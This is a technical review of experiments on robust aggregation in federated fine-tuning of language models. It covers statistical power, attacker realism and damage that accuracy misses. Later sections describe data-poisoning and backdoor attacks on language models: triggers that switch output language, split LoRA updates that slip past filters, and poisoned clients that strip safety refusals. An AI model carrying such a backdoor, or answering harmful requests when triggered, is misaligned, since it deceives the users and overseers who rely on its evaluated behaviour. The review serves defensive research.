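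With very uneven data (α = 0.1), Egger and colleagues found standard deviations of 1 to 6 points on SST-2 under FOE, most often 2. If clean and attacked runs both had a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs of each would give a standard error of 1.6 points for the gap in mean accuracy, and the gap would have to exceed 4.5 points to be significant. Other fine-tuning experiments have shown much larger variation, such as the 68-point difference between the Llama-2 runs with 40 percent of labels flipped.

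Small standard deviations can also be misleading. A standard deviation of 0.1 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. The clean SST-2 runs had standard deviations of 0.1 points at α = 1 and 0.6 points on the i.i.d. split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Would the gap hold on other test examples?

Repeating the training does not remove the chance error that comes from the choice of test examples. If a model is right on a share p of all possible examples, its accuracy on a random sample of N will vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

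Egger and colleagues do not state N, the number of test examples, but they follow the set-up of Malladi and colleagues, who tested on 1,000. If N is also 1,000 here, the clean model's standard error is 0.8 points on SST-2 and 1.2 on SNLI. If they used all 1,821 examples in the SST-2 test set from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the standard error on SST-2 would be 0.6 points.

The deviations between seeds probably do not include this error, because the runs likely shared one test set. If each SST-2 run had drawn its own 1,000 test examples, that alone would have made the scores vary by about 0.8 points, and three clean runs would rarely have come within 0.1 points of each other.

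Sharing a test set helps the comparison, because examples that are hard for both models lower both scores. If two models were tested on separate sets of 1,000, the gap on SST-2 would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the gap of 1.3. On a shared set, only the examples on which the models disagree matter. McNemar's test uses

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of examples that only the clean model gets right and c the number that only the attacked model gets right. The gap is significant at the 5 percent level if χ² exceeds 3.84.

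Let b be the number of examples that only the clean model gets right, and c the number that only the attacked model gets right. The SST-2 gap of 1.3 points on 1,000 examples means that b − c = 13. If b = 27 and c = 14, McNemar's χ² is 4.1 and the gap is just significant at the 5% level. If b = 57 and c = 44, the gap is the same but χ² is only 1.7. We can't calculate χ² from the accuracies alone, but we can find its minimum. The clean model makes 71 errors and the attacked model 84, so they disagree on at most 155 examples and χ² is at least 1.1. On SNLI, b − c is 82 and the models disagree on at most 396 examples, so χ² is at least 17. For a pair of models with these average scores, the SNLI gap would be significant however much their errors overlapped, but the significance of the SST-2 gap would depend on the overlap.

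### How small a gap an experiment can detect

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined this problem across research on language models. An experiment's power is the probability that its significance test will detect a real difference, and researchers conventionally want at least 80 percent. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that each GLUE task could detect with that power. For SST-2 it was 1.02 points, but papers that claimed a new record on the task improved accuracy by only 0.57 points on average. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging the SST-2 test set or no longer using it to compare models.

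Their figure of 1.02 points applies to models near 97 percent accuracy that agree on almost every example. With 1,000 test examples instead of 1,821, the same calculation gives about 1.4 points. Models near 93 percent usually disagree more often, which raises the figure further. All the SST-2 gaps in the main results of Egger and colleagues are below that figure.

Three seeds limit power in the same way. Suppose an attack lowers mean accuracy by 1 point and both groups of runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An experiment with three runs per group would detect the loss a little less than half the time. Five runs per group would raise the power to about 79 percent, and six to about 88 percent.

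A non-significant result from such an experiment is therefore poor evidence that an attack is harmless. The 1.2-point gap under FOE is compatible with no loss of accuracy, but also with a loss of almost 5 points.

Low power also distorts the significant results. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 points and the standard error is also 0.5. An estimate has to reach about 1 point to be significant, so every significant estimate of the loss is at least roughly twice its real size. Card and colleagues point out that this exaggeration spreads through the literature if only significant results get published. Researchers have a reason to prefer large gaps when they propose an attack and small ones when they propose a defence, so the distortion could go in either direction.

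More data would settle whether a gap exists, but the gap may still be too small to matter. As Zhu, Mak and colleagues stress, even a loss of 0.05 points becomes statistically significant with enough runs and test examples. The confidence interval for the gap is therefore more useful than the p-value, because it shows both whether zero is plausible and how large the loss might be.

### Picking the worst of four attacks

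Egger and colleagues add a column to their results with the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks. A defender wants to know the worst case, but the lowest of four estimates is on average lower than the lowest true accuracy, because taking the minimum favors estimates that came out low by chance.

Suppose four attacks are equally harmful, and accuracy after each one has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The mean of three runs then has a standard error of 0.58 points. The lowest of four such means is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true value, so the worst-case gap is on average 0.6 points too large. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 1.2 points too large. The bias is smaller when one attack is far worse than the others, because that attack will almost always have the lowest mean.

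On SST-2 at α = 1, the accuracies under sign flipping, FOE and the tailored attack lie within half a point of each other. That is less than the standard error of the FOE result, so the choice of worst attack is nearly arbitrary. Even on TREC, where sign flipping left accuracy 4 points lower than FOE did, the difference is weakly supported (t = 2.3, p ≈ 0.13). These data may not be able to settle the disagreement over whether FOE or sign flipping is the stronger attack.

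Testing several attacks also creates more chances for a false alarm. If none of four attacks did harm, the probability that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level could be as high as 20 percent. A simple correction is to require p below 0.0125 for each attack. The SNLI gap under sign flipping and the TREC gap under FOE with i.i.d. data pass this stricter test, but the gaps under sign flipping on SST-2 and TREC do not.

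Finding the worst attack with one set of seeds and then measuring its gap with new ones removes the selection bias. The new runs were not used to choose the attack, so their average is unbiased. This requires a few extra runs of one attack.

Picking the worst attack biases the gap upward, and picking the best round can shrink it. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

### Pairing clean and attacked runs

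Welch's test treats the clean and attacked runs as independent. If each attacked run uses the same seed as a clean run, the two can share a data split, batch order and random directions. A split that happens to be easy then raises both scores, and its effect cancels in their difference. Suppose three seeds give the following accuracies.

| Seed | Clean | Attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 1.1 |
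| 2 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 1.3 |

The average gap between clean and attacked accuracy is 1.1 points. Clean and attacked scores each have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so Welch's test gives t = 0.7, which is not significant. The three gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Their standard error is 0.2/√3 = 0.12, so a paired t-test gives t = 9.5 and p = 0.01.

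Pairing helps more when the seed affects both runs in the same way. If s and u are the standard deviations of the two runs' scores and r is the correlation between paired scores, the variance of a single gap is s² + u² − 2rsu. With r = 0.9 and equal deviations, pairing removes 90 percent of the variance. With r = 0 it removes nothing, and the test has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired one. Sharing the random directions probably adds little correlation, because the attack soon moves the model to a point where the same direction has a different effect. The division of the data lasts for the whole run, so pairing should help most when the data is uneven and the split decides which honest clients hold a rare class.

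Egger and colleagues may well have reused their seeds, but readers cannot run a paired test from means and standard deviations alone. A paired test requires the three individual scores behind each mean, and McNemar's test requires the models' answers to each test example.

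## Whether the tested attackers are realistic or the worst possible

More seeds and test examples make the measured accuracy gap more certain, but only for attackers that behave like those in the experiment. The gap may overstate the danger, because real attackers may control fewer clients and know less, or understate it, because they may find a stronger attack than the four that Egger and colleagues ran on RoBERTa-large.

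### How many clients an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers assume impossibly large attacks. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would need to control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attackers with far smaller shares of the clients against plain averaging of client updates. The table gives accuracy in percent on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

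| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients corrupt their data | 0.01% of clients forge updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the results in the last column are hard to reconcile with that. When one client in ten thousand sent forged updates, accuracy fell by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, more than under any attack in the main RoBERTa-large experiments. Their conclusion is better supported for servers that use some defence. With a robust aggregation rule, attacks by 1 percent of the clients lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in most settings, and shortening long updates worked about as well as more elaborate rules.

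Chen and colleagues similarly object to attacks that need 20 to 50 percent of the clients to be hostile, and consider 1 to 10 percent realistic. They also object that many experiments let the same number of hostile clients take part in every round, whereas a large service picks a few clients at random.

### What random selection changes

In their example, a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, and the attacker wants at least four of the ten to be hostile with 99 percent probability. Chen and colleagues calculate that it must compromise at least 71 clients. That figure treats the ten picks as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. If the ten are all different and H of the 100 clients are hostile, the probability is

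P(at least 4) = 1 − Σ C(H, k) · C(100 − H, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where k runs from 0 to 3 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This reaches 99 percent at H = 69. The correction is small, and the formula also covers less ambitious attackers.

| Hostile clients among 100 | Average number among the ten | Rounds with none (%) | Rounds with four or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
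| 1 | 0.1 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 21 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 84 |
| 69 | 6.9 | 0 | 99.1 |

An attacker with ten clients almost never gets four into the same round, but few attacks need four in nearly every round. Random selection leaves the average hostile share unchanged, since the second column is always a tenth of the first. Under plain averaging, sign flipping therefore slows learning as much on average with random selection as without it.

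Sampling clients each round can even help an attacker against a trimmed mean. Suppose 25 of the 100 clients are hostile and the server deletes the three highest and three lowest values. A round includes 2.5 hostile clients on average, but 21 percent of rounds include four or more, and trimming then no longer caps their influence. The server therefore has to trim enough values to cover rounds with more hostile clients than average.

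A second calculation by Chen and colleagues exaggerates the attacker's difficulty. They put the chance of attacking for five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, which is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. If the attacker controls ten clients, at least one of them takes part in 67 percent of rounds, and the chance that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is about 13 percent. Such a streak is almost certain to occur at some point in 500 rounds.

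Chen and colleagues compare backdoors under "ideal" and "practical" settings. Under ideal settings, several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets. Under practical settings, the results depended heavily on the data. On hospital records, one backdoor remained effective while three others had much lower success rates. Several backdoors stayed strong on film reviews and news items, but those results appear only as curves, without numbers, so the size of any change is uncertain.

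As Chen and colleagues define them, the two settings in this comparison differ in how uneven the data, devices and connections are, and both cover shares of hostile clients from 1 to 10 percent. The lower success rates on hospital records are therefore evidence about the effect of uneven conditions, but they don't show how much an attacker loses by controlling 5 percent of clients instead of 25.

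### A dozen organisations

The argument from numbers applies to phones. But if twelve hospitals or banks fine-tune a model together, all of them may take part in every round, and an attacker needs three clients instead of millions. The RoBERTa-large experiments resemble this case, with three hostile clients among twelve.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates unlikely here too, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They also found that corrupted data did no harm in groups of this kind, even under plain averaging. Contracts plausibly deter an organisation from sabotaging its partners under its own name, but they do less to prevent a break-in. Professional maintenance can also be a shared weakness, because if three of the twelve participants use the same supplier, one intrusion there could compromise all three. A quarter is a cautious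 figure to plan for in a small group, though probably not a typical one.

The intended use of CYBER-0 complicates this defence. Egger and colleagues recommend the method for edge devices with little memory and bandwidth, such as phones. Hospitals and banks have less need to reduce an update to one number. On a service with millions of phones, it is implausible that a quarter of them would be hostile.

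### How much the attacker needs to see

An attacker who couldn't see the honest clients' slopes could not run any of the four attacks on RoBERTa-large exactly, but reversal may work nearly as well without them. A hostile client has the shared seed and some data of its own, so it can compute its own slope and send a large number with the opposite sign. When its slope has the same sign as the honest average, this affects the trimmed mean in the same way as FOE with a large multiplier. It will guess the sign wrong mostly in rounds where the honest average is close to zero, and those rounds contribute least to learning. Very uneven data would make the guess less reliable.

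An experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) supports this. They trained a network on MNIST with 20 workers, three of them hostile, and gave each worker only a few of the digits. The server mixed the updates, then applied a robust rule. When each hostile worker reversed its own gradient, which requires no knowledge of the others, accuracy ended between 76.5 and 86.1 percent, depending on the training method and the rule. In another attack, the hostile workers behaved honestly for 50 steps, then sent the honest average multiplied by −2. Accuracy then stayed between about 88 and 96 percent. The better-informed attack did less damage, perhaps because a vector twice as long is easier for the rule to exclude.

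### Attacks tuned to the defence

An experiment measures the damage done by the attacks it tests, but an untested attack could do more. The damage from the worst of four tested attacks is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible damage, apart from random variation in the measurements.

Egger and colleagues' MNIST experiment shows how inaccurate such a bound can be. The table covers the runs in which the server mixed updates before applying a robust rule, and FOE's search either ignored or included the mixing. Accuracies are in percent, and the unattacked baseline is 91.0.

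| What clients send | Rule after mixing | FOE, mixing ignored | FOE, mixing included | Sign flipping | ALIE, mixing included | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | Trimmed mean | 76.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Full gradients | Krum | 73.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| 64 numbers per step | Trimmed mean | 74.0 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| 64 numbers per step | Krum | 70.4 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 87.1 |

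The four defences lost between 13.5 and 23 points when the search included the mixing, so the 15-point drop already reported for the third row was not unusual.

However, sign flipping, which needs no tuning, would have revealed much of the problem. It left accuracy at 59.2 percent in the third row, so leaving out the fully tuned FOE would have changed the worst case by only 0.3 points. With full gradients, leaving it out would have changed the worst case by 8.8 points for the trimmed mean and 7.7 for Krum. Running several different attacks can therefore replace some of the tuning, but not reliably.

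### Was RoBERTa-large tested as hard?

The server used the trimmed mean without mixing, so the search behind FOE and ALIE covered the whole defence. But neither that search nor the added attack designed for the trimmed mean reliably finds the most harmful update.

Each client sends one number, and the trimmed mean confines the result to an interval, so in each round the attacker can only choose a point in that interval. An attacker would slow learning most by always sending an extreme number with the sign opposite to the honest average. Sign flipping may send a number that isn't extreme enough, and FOE's search may choose the wrong end of the interval. Egger and colleagues did not run an attack that always picks the harmful end, although it would be simpler than the four they did run. It should do at least as much harm per round as any of them, but how much more it would reduce accuracy is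 unknown.

Even in that attack, the attacker plans only one round ahead. A patient attacker could pick a bad model in advance, for example one that answers "terrible" to every review, and in each round choose the end of the interval that moves the shared model towards it. The attacker could also behave honestly until the last few rounds. A late attack would hardly lower the reported accuracies, because they come from each run's best round.

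### What a convergence proof covers

Unlike a set of experiments, a proof can cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of. But the convergence theorems apply to the experiments only if the experiments meet the theorems' conditions.

The general theorem for CYBER-0 requires the number of random directions per round to be of the same order as the number of parameters. For RoBERTa-large, that means hundreds of millions of directions, each needing two error measurements, and messages as long as an ordinary gradient, so the method would lose its whole advantage. Egger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which use one direction, don't meet this condition. They prove a second theorem that needs only the minimum of about 1,000 directions calculated earlier, but it also assumes that the error never changes faster than some fixed rate.

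At that minimum, the second theorem still promises nothing. Its limit contains the factor

(1 + ε)/(1 − ε), with ε = √(N/ν),

where ν is the number of directions and N the required minimum. When ν equals N, ε is 1 and the factor is infinite. With four times the minimum, ε is one half and the factor is 3. A useful guarantee would therefore need several thousand directions per round.

Both theorems also seem too strong. As printed, they multiply every remaining term that depends on the attack by the step size, so small enough steps and enough rounds would eliminate the attack's effect. That is impossible when honest clients disagree. Suppose nine of twelve clients report that a parameter should be 0 and three report that it should be 4. If the three are hostile, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and three of the other nine are hostile, the honest clients' average is 12/9, or about 1.33.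 The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its result must be at least 2/3 away from one of the two answers. In the proof of the general theorem, the step size multiplies both the squared gradient and the error due to the attack, so dividing by it should remove it from both. The printed formula appears to keep it in the error term by mistake.

Bolatov and colleagues state this limit openly. For their method, which gives every step a fixed length, they prove that the smallest expected gradient in K steps is at most

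(a term that shrinks like 1/K^(1/4)) + 4κζ,

where ζ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and κ is a robustness coefficient similar to the one defined earlier. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps, and the second never shrinks, as in the bound of Allouah and colleagues. The theorem also covers only the best step of the run, and a server without clean data has no sure way of finding it.

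A small gradient doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, since training can settle at a model that classifies badly. For RoBERTa-large with one direction per round, only the interval around the trimmed mean is certain, and it limits each round separately. The theorems provide no limit on what an attacker can achieve over 20,000 rounds.

### Half the clients or more

Fake accounts could give an attacker a majority in a system that anyone can join. No rule that looks only at the updates can defend against that, because the updates don't show which group is honest. Even with a minority of six hostile clients among sixteen, FOE kept RoBERTa-large's accuracy on SST-2 at about its starting level.

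*Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, gives the server a small set of trusted examples. In each round, the server measures how much each client's update, applied separately, lowers the error on these examples. It ignores updates that raise the error in that round and weights the others according to how much the client's updates have helped in this round and earlier ones. The proof requires only one honest client, but it also assumes that the trusted examples resemble the honest clients' data.

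The method was tested on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 trusted recordings from a public dataset. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. FLTrust is an older method that also uses trusted data.

| Defence | No attack | Label flipping, 3 of 5 hostile | Random updates, 3 of 5 | FOE, 4 of 5 | ALIE, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
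| None | 81.1 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 80.8 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 59.4 |
| FLTrust | 80.0 | 75.3 | 17.4 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Bant | 83.0 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 77.0 |

Two hostile hospitals were enough for ALIE to ruin the undefended model, although ALIE was the mildest attack on RoBERTa-large. A detector that flagged every recording would also score near 12 if between 6 and 7 percent of the recordings showed the condition. Bant withstood all four attacks, but it lost 15 points under FOE. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a round without an attack took only about 12 percent longer with the check than with no defence.

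None of these attacks was designed to get past Bant. A reversed update raises the error on the 100 trusted recordings, so the server rejects it. An attacker who knew the defence would look for an update that lowers the error on those recordings and raises it on others. Given the MNIST results, it would be unwise to assume that such an attack would fail.

A server that holds trusted examples could also fine-tune a pretrained encoder on them without any clients. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class and got 92.7 percent accuracy on SST-2 and 77.2 percent on SNLI, while the federated runs got 91.6 and 76.1 percent under the worst attacks. The two groups used different fine-tuning methods, but on these tasks a server with a few dozen trusted examples might do as well on its own. On TREC, the federated runs did better even under attack, with 87.7 percent against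 84.8.

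## Damage that test accuracy does not register

The four attacks on RoBERTa-large are all designed to lower accuracy, but an attacker with a different goal can succeed completely while test accuracy stays close to the clean baseline.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy almost unchanged

Besides the version of ALIE that lowers accuracy, Baruch and colleagues built one that plants a backdoor. Twelve of the 51 workers were hostile, and the attacker wanted the model to put any image with a bright square in its top left corner into class 0. The hostile workers trained the model to do this while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and the share of marked images that the model put into class 0, both in percent.

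| Rule | MNIST, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | MNIST, marked | CIFAR-10, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Plain mean | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost every time against all three robust rules, and the accuracy gap never exceeded 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the robust rules lost 4 to 8 points. Baruch and colleagues think that loss would probably not raise suspicion on a new task, where the expected accuracy is unknown. Plain averaging diluted the backdoor at these settings. But when the attacker used a larger shift and gave the backdoor more weight, the backdoor worked every time on MNIST under plain averaging too, and accuracy was still 95.6 percent.

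The accuracy gap is small because ordinary inputs rarely contain the trigger. If a fraction q of inputs contain it, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by at most q, plus any loss that planting it causes on other inputs. A trigger that occurs in one review in a thousand accounts for a loss of at most 0.1 percentage points, and a standard test set may not contain it at all.

The attacker also has reasons to keep the remaining accuracy loss small. In Baruch and colleagues' procedure, the server keeps the most accurate version of the model, which may be one without the backdoor if the backdoor lowers accuracy. A visible drop could also prompt the server to test the effect of blocking groups of workers. A paper that reports accuracy alone will therefore make the most successful backdoors look harmless. It also has to report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that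 produce the attacker's chosen output.

That rate should be compared with the clean model's, which Baruch and colleagues do not report. About a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to class 0, so a clean model would assign roughly a tenth of the marked images to that class, unless the test excluded its true members. The 7.3 percent under plain averaging is not evidence of a backdoor.

One kind of attack is designed to leave no accuracy gap from the clean baseline. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a hidden change to a language model that does not alter its outputs but lets the attacker reconstruct examples from the fine-tuning data, in theory thousands of them. The attack harms the people whose data was used, and no test of the model's answers would reveal that harm.

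### The number of poisoned examples

An attack that flips labels has to outweigh the correct ones, so its strength depends on the share of labels it flips. The success of a backdoor seems to depend instead on the number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

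They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the size of the dataset made little difference. One backdoor made GPT-3.5-Turbo switch from English to German. It reached a success rate above 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs is

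success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) requires only about 17 percent more poisoned examples for the same 80 percent success.

A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the planted behaviour. A flipped label on a film review, however, conflicts with the correct labels on similar reviews.

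Souly and colleagues trained each model centrally, without clients or a robust aggregation rule, so the number of poisoned examples needed in federated fine-tuning may differ. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a federated study by Zhao and colleagues in which poisoned examples made up less than 10 percent of the training data and were scattered among honest clients. The attack's success rate rose above 85 percent, and existing defences missed the backdoor because they are designed to detect hostile clients.

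Souly and colleagues also tested how a backdoor affects ordinary abilities, using a Llama model that had learned one from 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. The model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them without it. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the original model and of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Each score comes from 100 questions.

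| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76 | 58 | 69 |

The accuracy gaps are negative, at −25, −13 and −11 points, so anyone choosing between the two fine-tuned models by accuracy would pick the one with the backdoor. Fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models then had trouble answering with a letter. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned data was more varied and so preserved more of the original model's abilities. If they had used the original model as the baseline, poisoning would have appeared to lower accuracy by 7 to 30 points. Each column describes a single model, so the poisoned model's advantage may not recur in other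 runs.

### Updates that clients send in two parts

Generated text often has no single correct label, so researchers score it by its similarity to a reference answer, its fluency, or another model's rating. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports backdoored question-answering models that were nearly indistinguishable from cleanly trained ones on such scores. The attacker in that study is the server, so a robust aggregation rule would not help.

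Many experiments on generative models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside each large weight matrix. The model adds their product AB to the frozen weights. In some federated systems, clients send A and B to a server, which checks and averages the two matrices separately. But the product of the averages can differ from the average of the products. Suppose one client sends A = 2 and B = 0, and another sends A = 0 and B = 2. Each product is zero, so neither client would change the model alone. The averages are A = 1 and B = 1, so their product changes the model by 1.

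*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. Each matrix from a hostile client looks ordinary by itself, but the matrices steer the model once the server combines them. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a public set of instructions and answers, with ten clients, two of them hostile. In the table, BLEU measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, so lower values mean more fluent text. The last two columns give the percentage of answers with openly malicious content.

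| Model | BLEU, clean | BLEU, attacked | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, attacked | Malicious, clean | Malicious, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 21.6 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 18.0 | 38.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 21.3 | 70.1 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

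On LLaMA-33B, BLEU did not change, while the share of malicious answers rose from 3.1 to 5.1 percent, or about 30 more among 1,500 test answers. On LLaMA-13B, BLEU improved.

The attack is easier to notice than Dong and colleagues suggest, though. Perplexity doubled on two of the LLaMA models and more than tripled on ChatGLM-6B, although they write that the attack preserves surface fluency. They also write that BLEU on LLaMA-13B fell from 0.83 to 0.71, but in their table these are the attacked scores of LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-7B, so they may have mixed up the columns. The maximum BLEU loss of 14.5 percent in their abstract matches the same two numbers, but the largest loss in the table is 25 percent, on ChatGLM-6B.

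Three filters that inspect clients' updates caught at most 1.2 percent of the malicious ones. None of them used a trimmed mean, so the experiment doesn't show whether trimming would have limited the damage. Dong and colleagues recommend that servers also check the product AB, though this makes LoRA less efficient.

### Lost safety behaviour

Later fine-tuning can undo a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, either generally or only when a trigger is present. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both cases in *FedGraph*, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each and ten clients, up to four of them hostile. The table shows how often (in percent) LLaMA-2-7B-Chat behaved as the attacker wanted under plain averaging and one of the five backdoor methods they tried.

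| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 0 | 70.7 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0 | 50.0 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| Misclassifying SST-2 reviews | 51.0 | 73.2 |

The negative tone and the refusals were true backdoors, since they never appeared without the trigger. The trigger made hardly any difference to compliance with harmful requests, because the attack had weakened the model's refusals in general, which any safety test would detect. The SST-2 figure of 51 percent may mean very little, because a clean model gives each label to about half of the reviews. The comparison includes no clean run, but compliance with harmful requests fell to 1 percent when the server used the defence that Chen, Xu and colleagues propose, so the attack probably caused most of the 44 percent. Their defence treats unusually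 close agreement between clients as suspicious, whereas Krum favours it.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) included a clean run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with ten clients on two collections of chat conversations, and the hostile clients trained on unsafe answers. They measured safety as the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, scored once with keyword rules and once with a language model. They also measured the quality of ordinary answers with the benchmark MT-Bench, which has a maximum score of 10.

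| Honest clients' data | Measure | All honest | 2 of 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Safe, by keyword rules | 90.8 | 60.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Safe, by language model | 75.8 | 20.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Answer quality | 2.72 | 3.18 |
| WildChat | Safe, by keyword rules | 84.8 | 52.5 |
| WildChat | Safe, by language model | 53.9 | 10.6 |
| WildChat | Answer quality | 4.17 | 3.78 |

The hostile clients lowered safety by 30 to 55 points, while the quality score rose on LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly on the other collection. On LMSYS-Chat, the attack would have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured only quality.

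Existing robust aggregation rules barely helped. With three of ten clients hostile, the keyword score on LMSYS-Chat was 51.7 percent under plain averaging, 51.5 under the trimmed mean and 61.7 under the best of the seven rules tested. But this is a poor test of the rules, because the server picked only three clients per round. A trimmed mean of three updates can remove at most one at each end, and in 18 percent of rounds at least two are hostile. Krum's original guarantee does not cover even one hostile client among three.

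Tao and colleagues' own defence raised the score to 91.9 percent. It uses a classifier trained in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The malicious examples apparently came from the same sources as the attackers' data, so the classifier may do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) shows how little task accuracy reveals about safety. Twelve honest clients fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a small chat model, on medical exam questions (MedQA), while three hostile clients trained on harmful material. Both columns of the table are in percent. DnC and clipped clustering are robust rules that filter out suspicious updates.

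| Rule | MedQA accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.9 | 1.3 |
| Plain mean | 64.5 | 83.5 |
| Median | 63.5 | 84.5 |
| Geometric median | 64.7 | 83.5 |
| DnC | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Clipped clustering | 63.7 | 0.0 |

The five fine-tuned models scored within 1.2 points of each other on MedQA, but two of them answered almost no harmful requests and three answered more than 80% of them. The baseline is the untuned model, so the 7.6-point improvement under plain averaging does not measure accuracy lost to poisoning. The runs with DnC and clipped clustering kept the refusals intact, so they can partly substitute for a clean run. They scored about the same on MedQA as the others, so the hostile clients probably reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

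The damage also lasted after the attackers left. In another experiment, hostile clients took part only in the early rounds, and the model's compliance with harmful requests hardly changed over several more rounds with only honest clients. Souly and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning could erase their backdoor, but this took up to 100,000 examples, whereas the honest clients here used roughly 10,000. Extra safety training at the end brought compliance below 10 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by up to 3 percent on MedQA and 20 percent on mathematics problems.

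### Harm concentrated in one class, topic or client

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, and so is the gap:

gap = Σ q(c) · gap(c),

where q(c) is the share of test examples in class c and gap(c) is the loss of accuracy in that class. A rare class can therefore fail completely without much effect on the total. Only 9 of the 500 questions in TREC's standard test set ask about an abbreviation, so a model that never recognised one would lose at most 1.8 points. The RoBERTa-large gap of 1.4 points on TREC under ALIE could be a slight loss everywhere or the loss of most of that class. A loss in one class can also cancel a gain in another and leave no gap at all.

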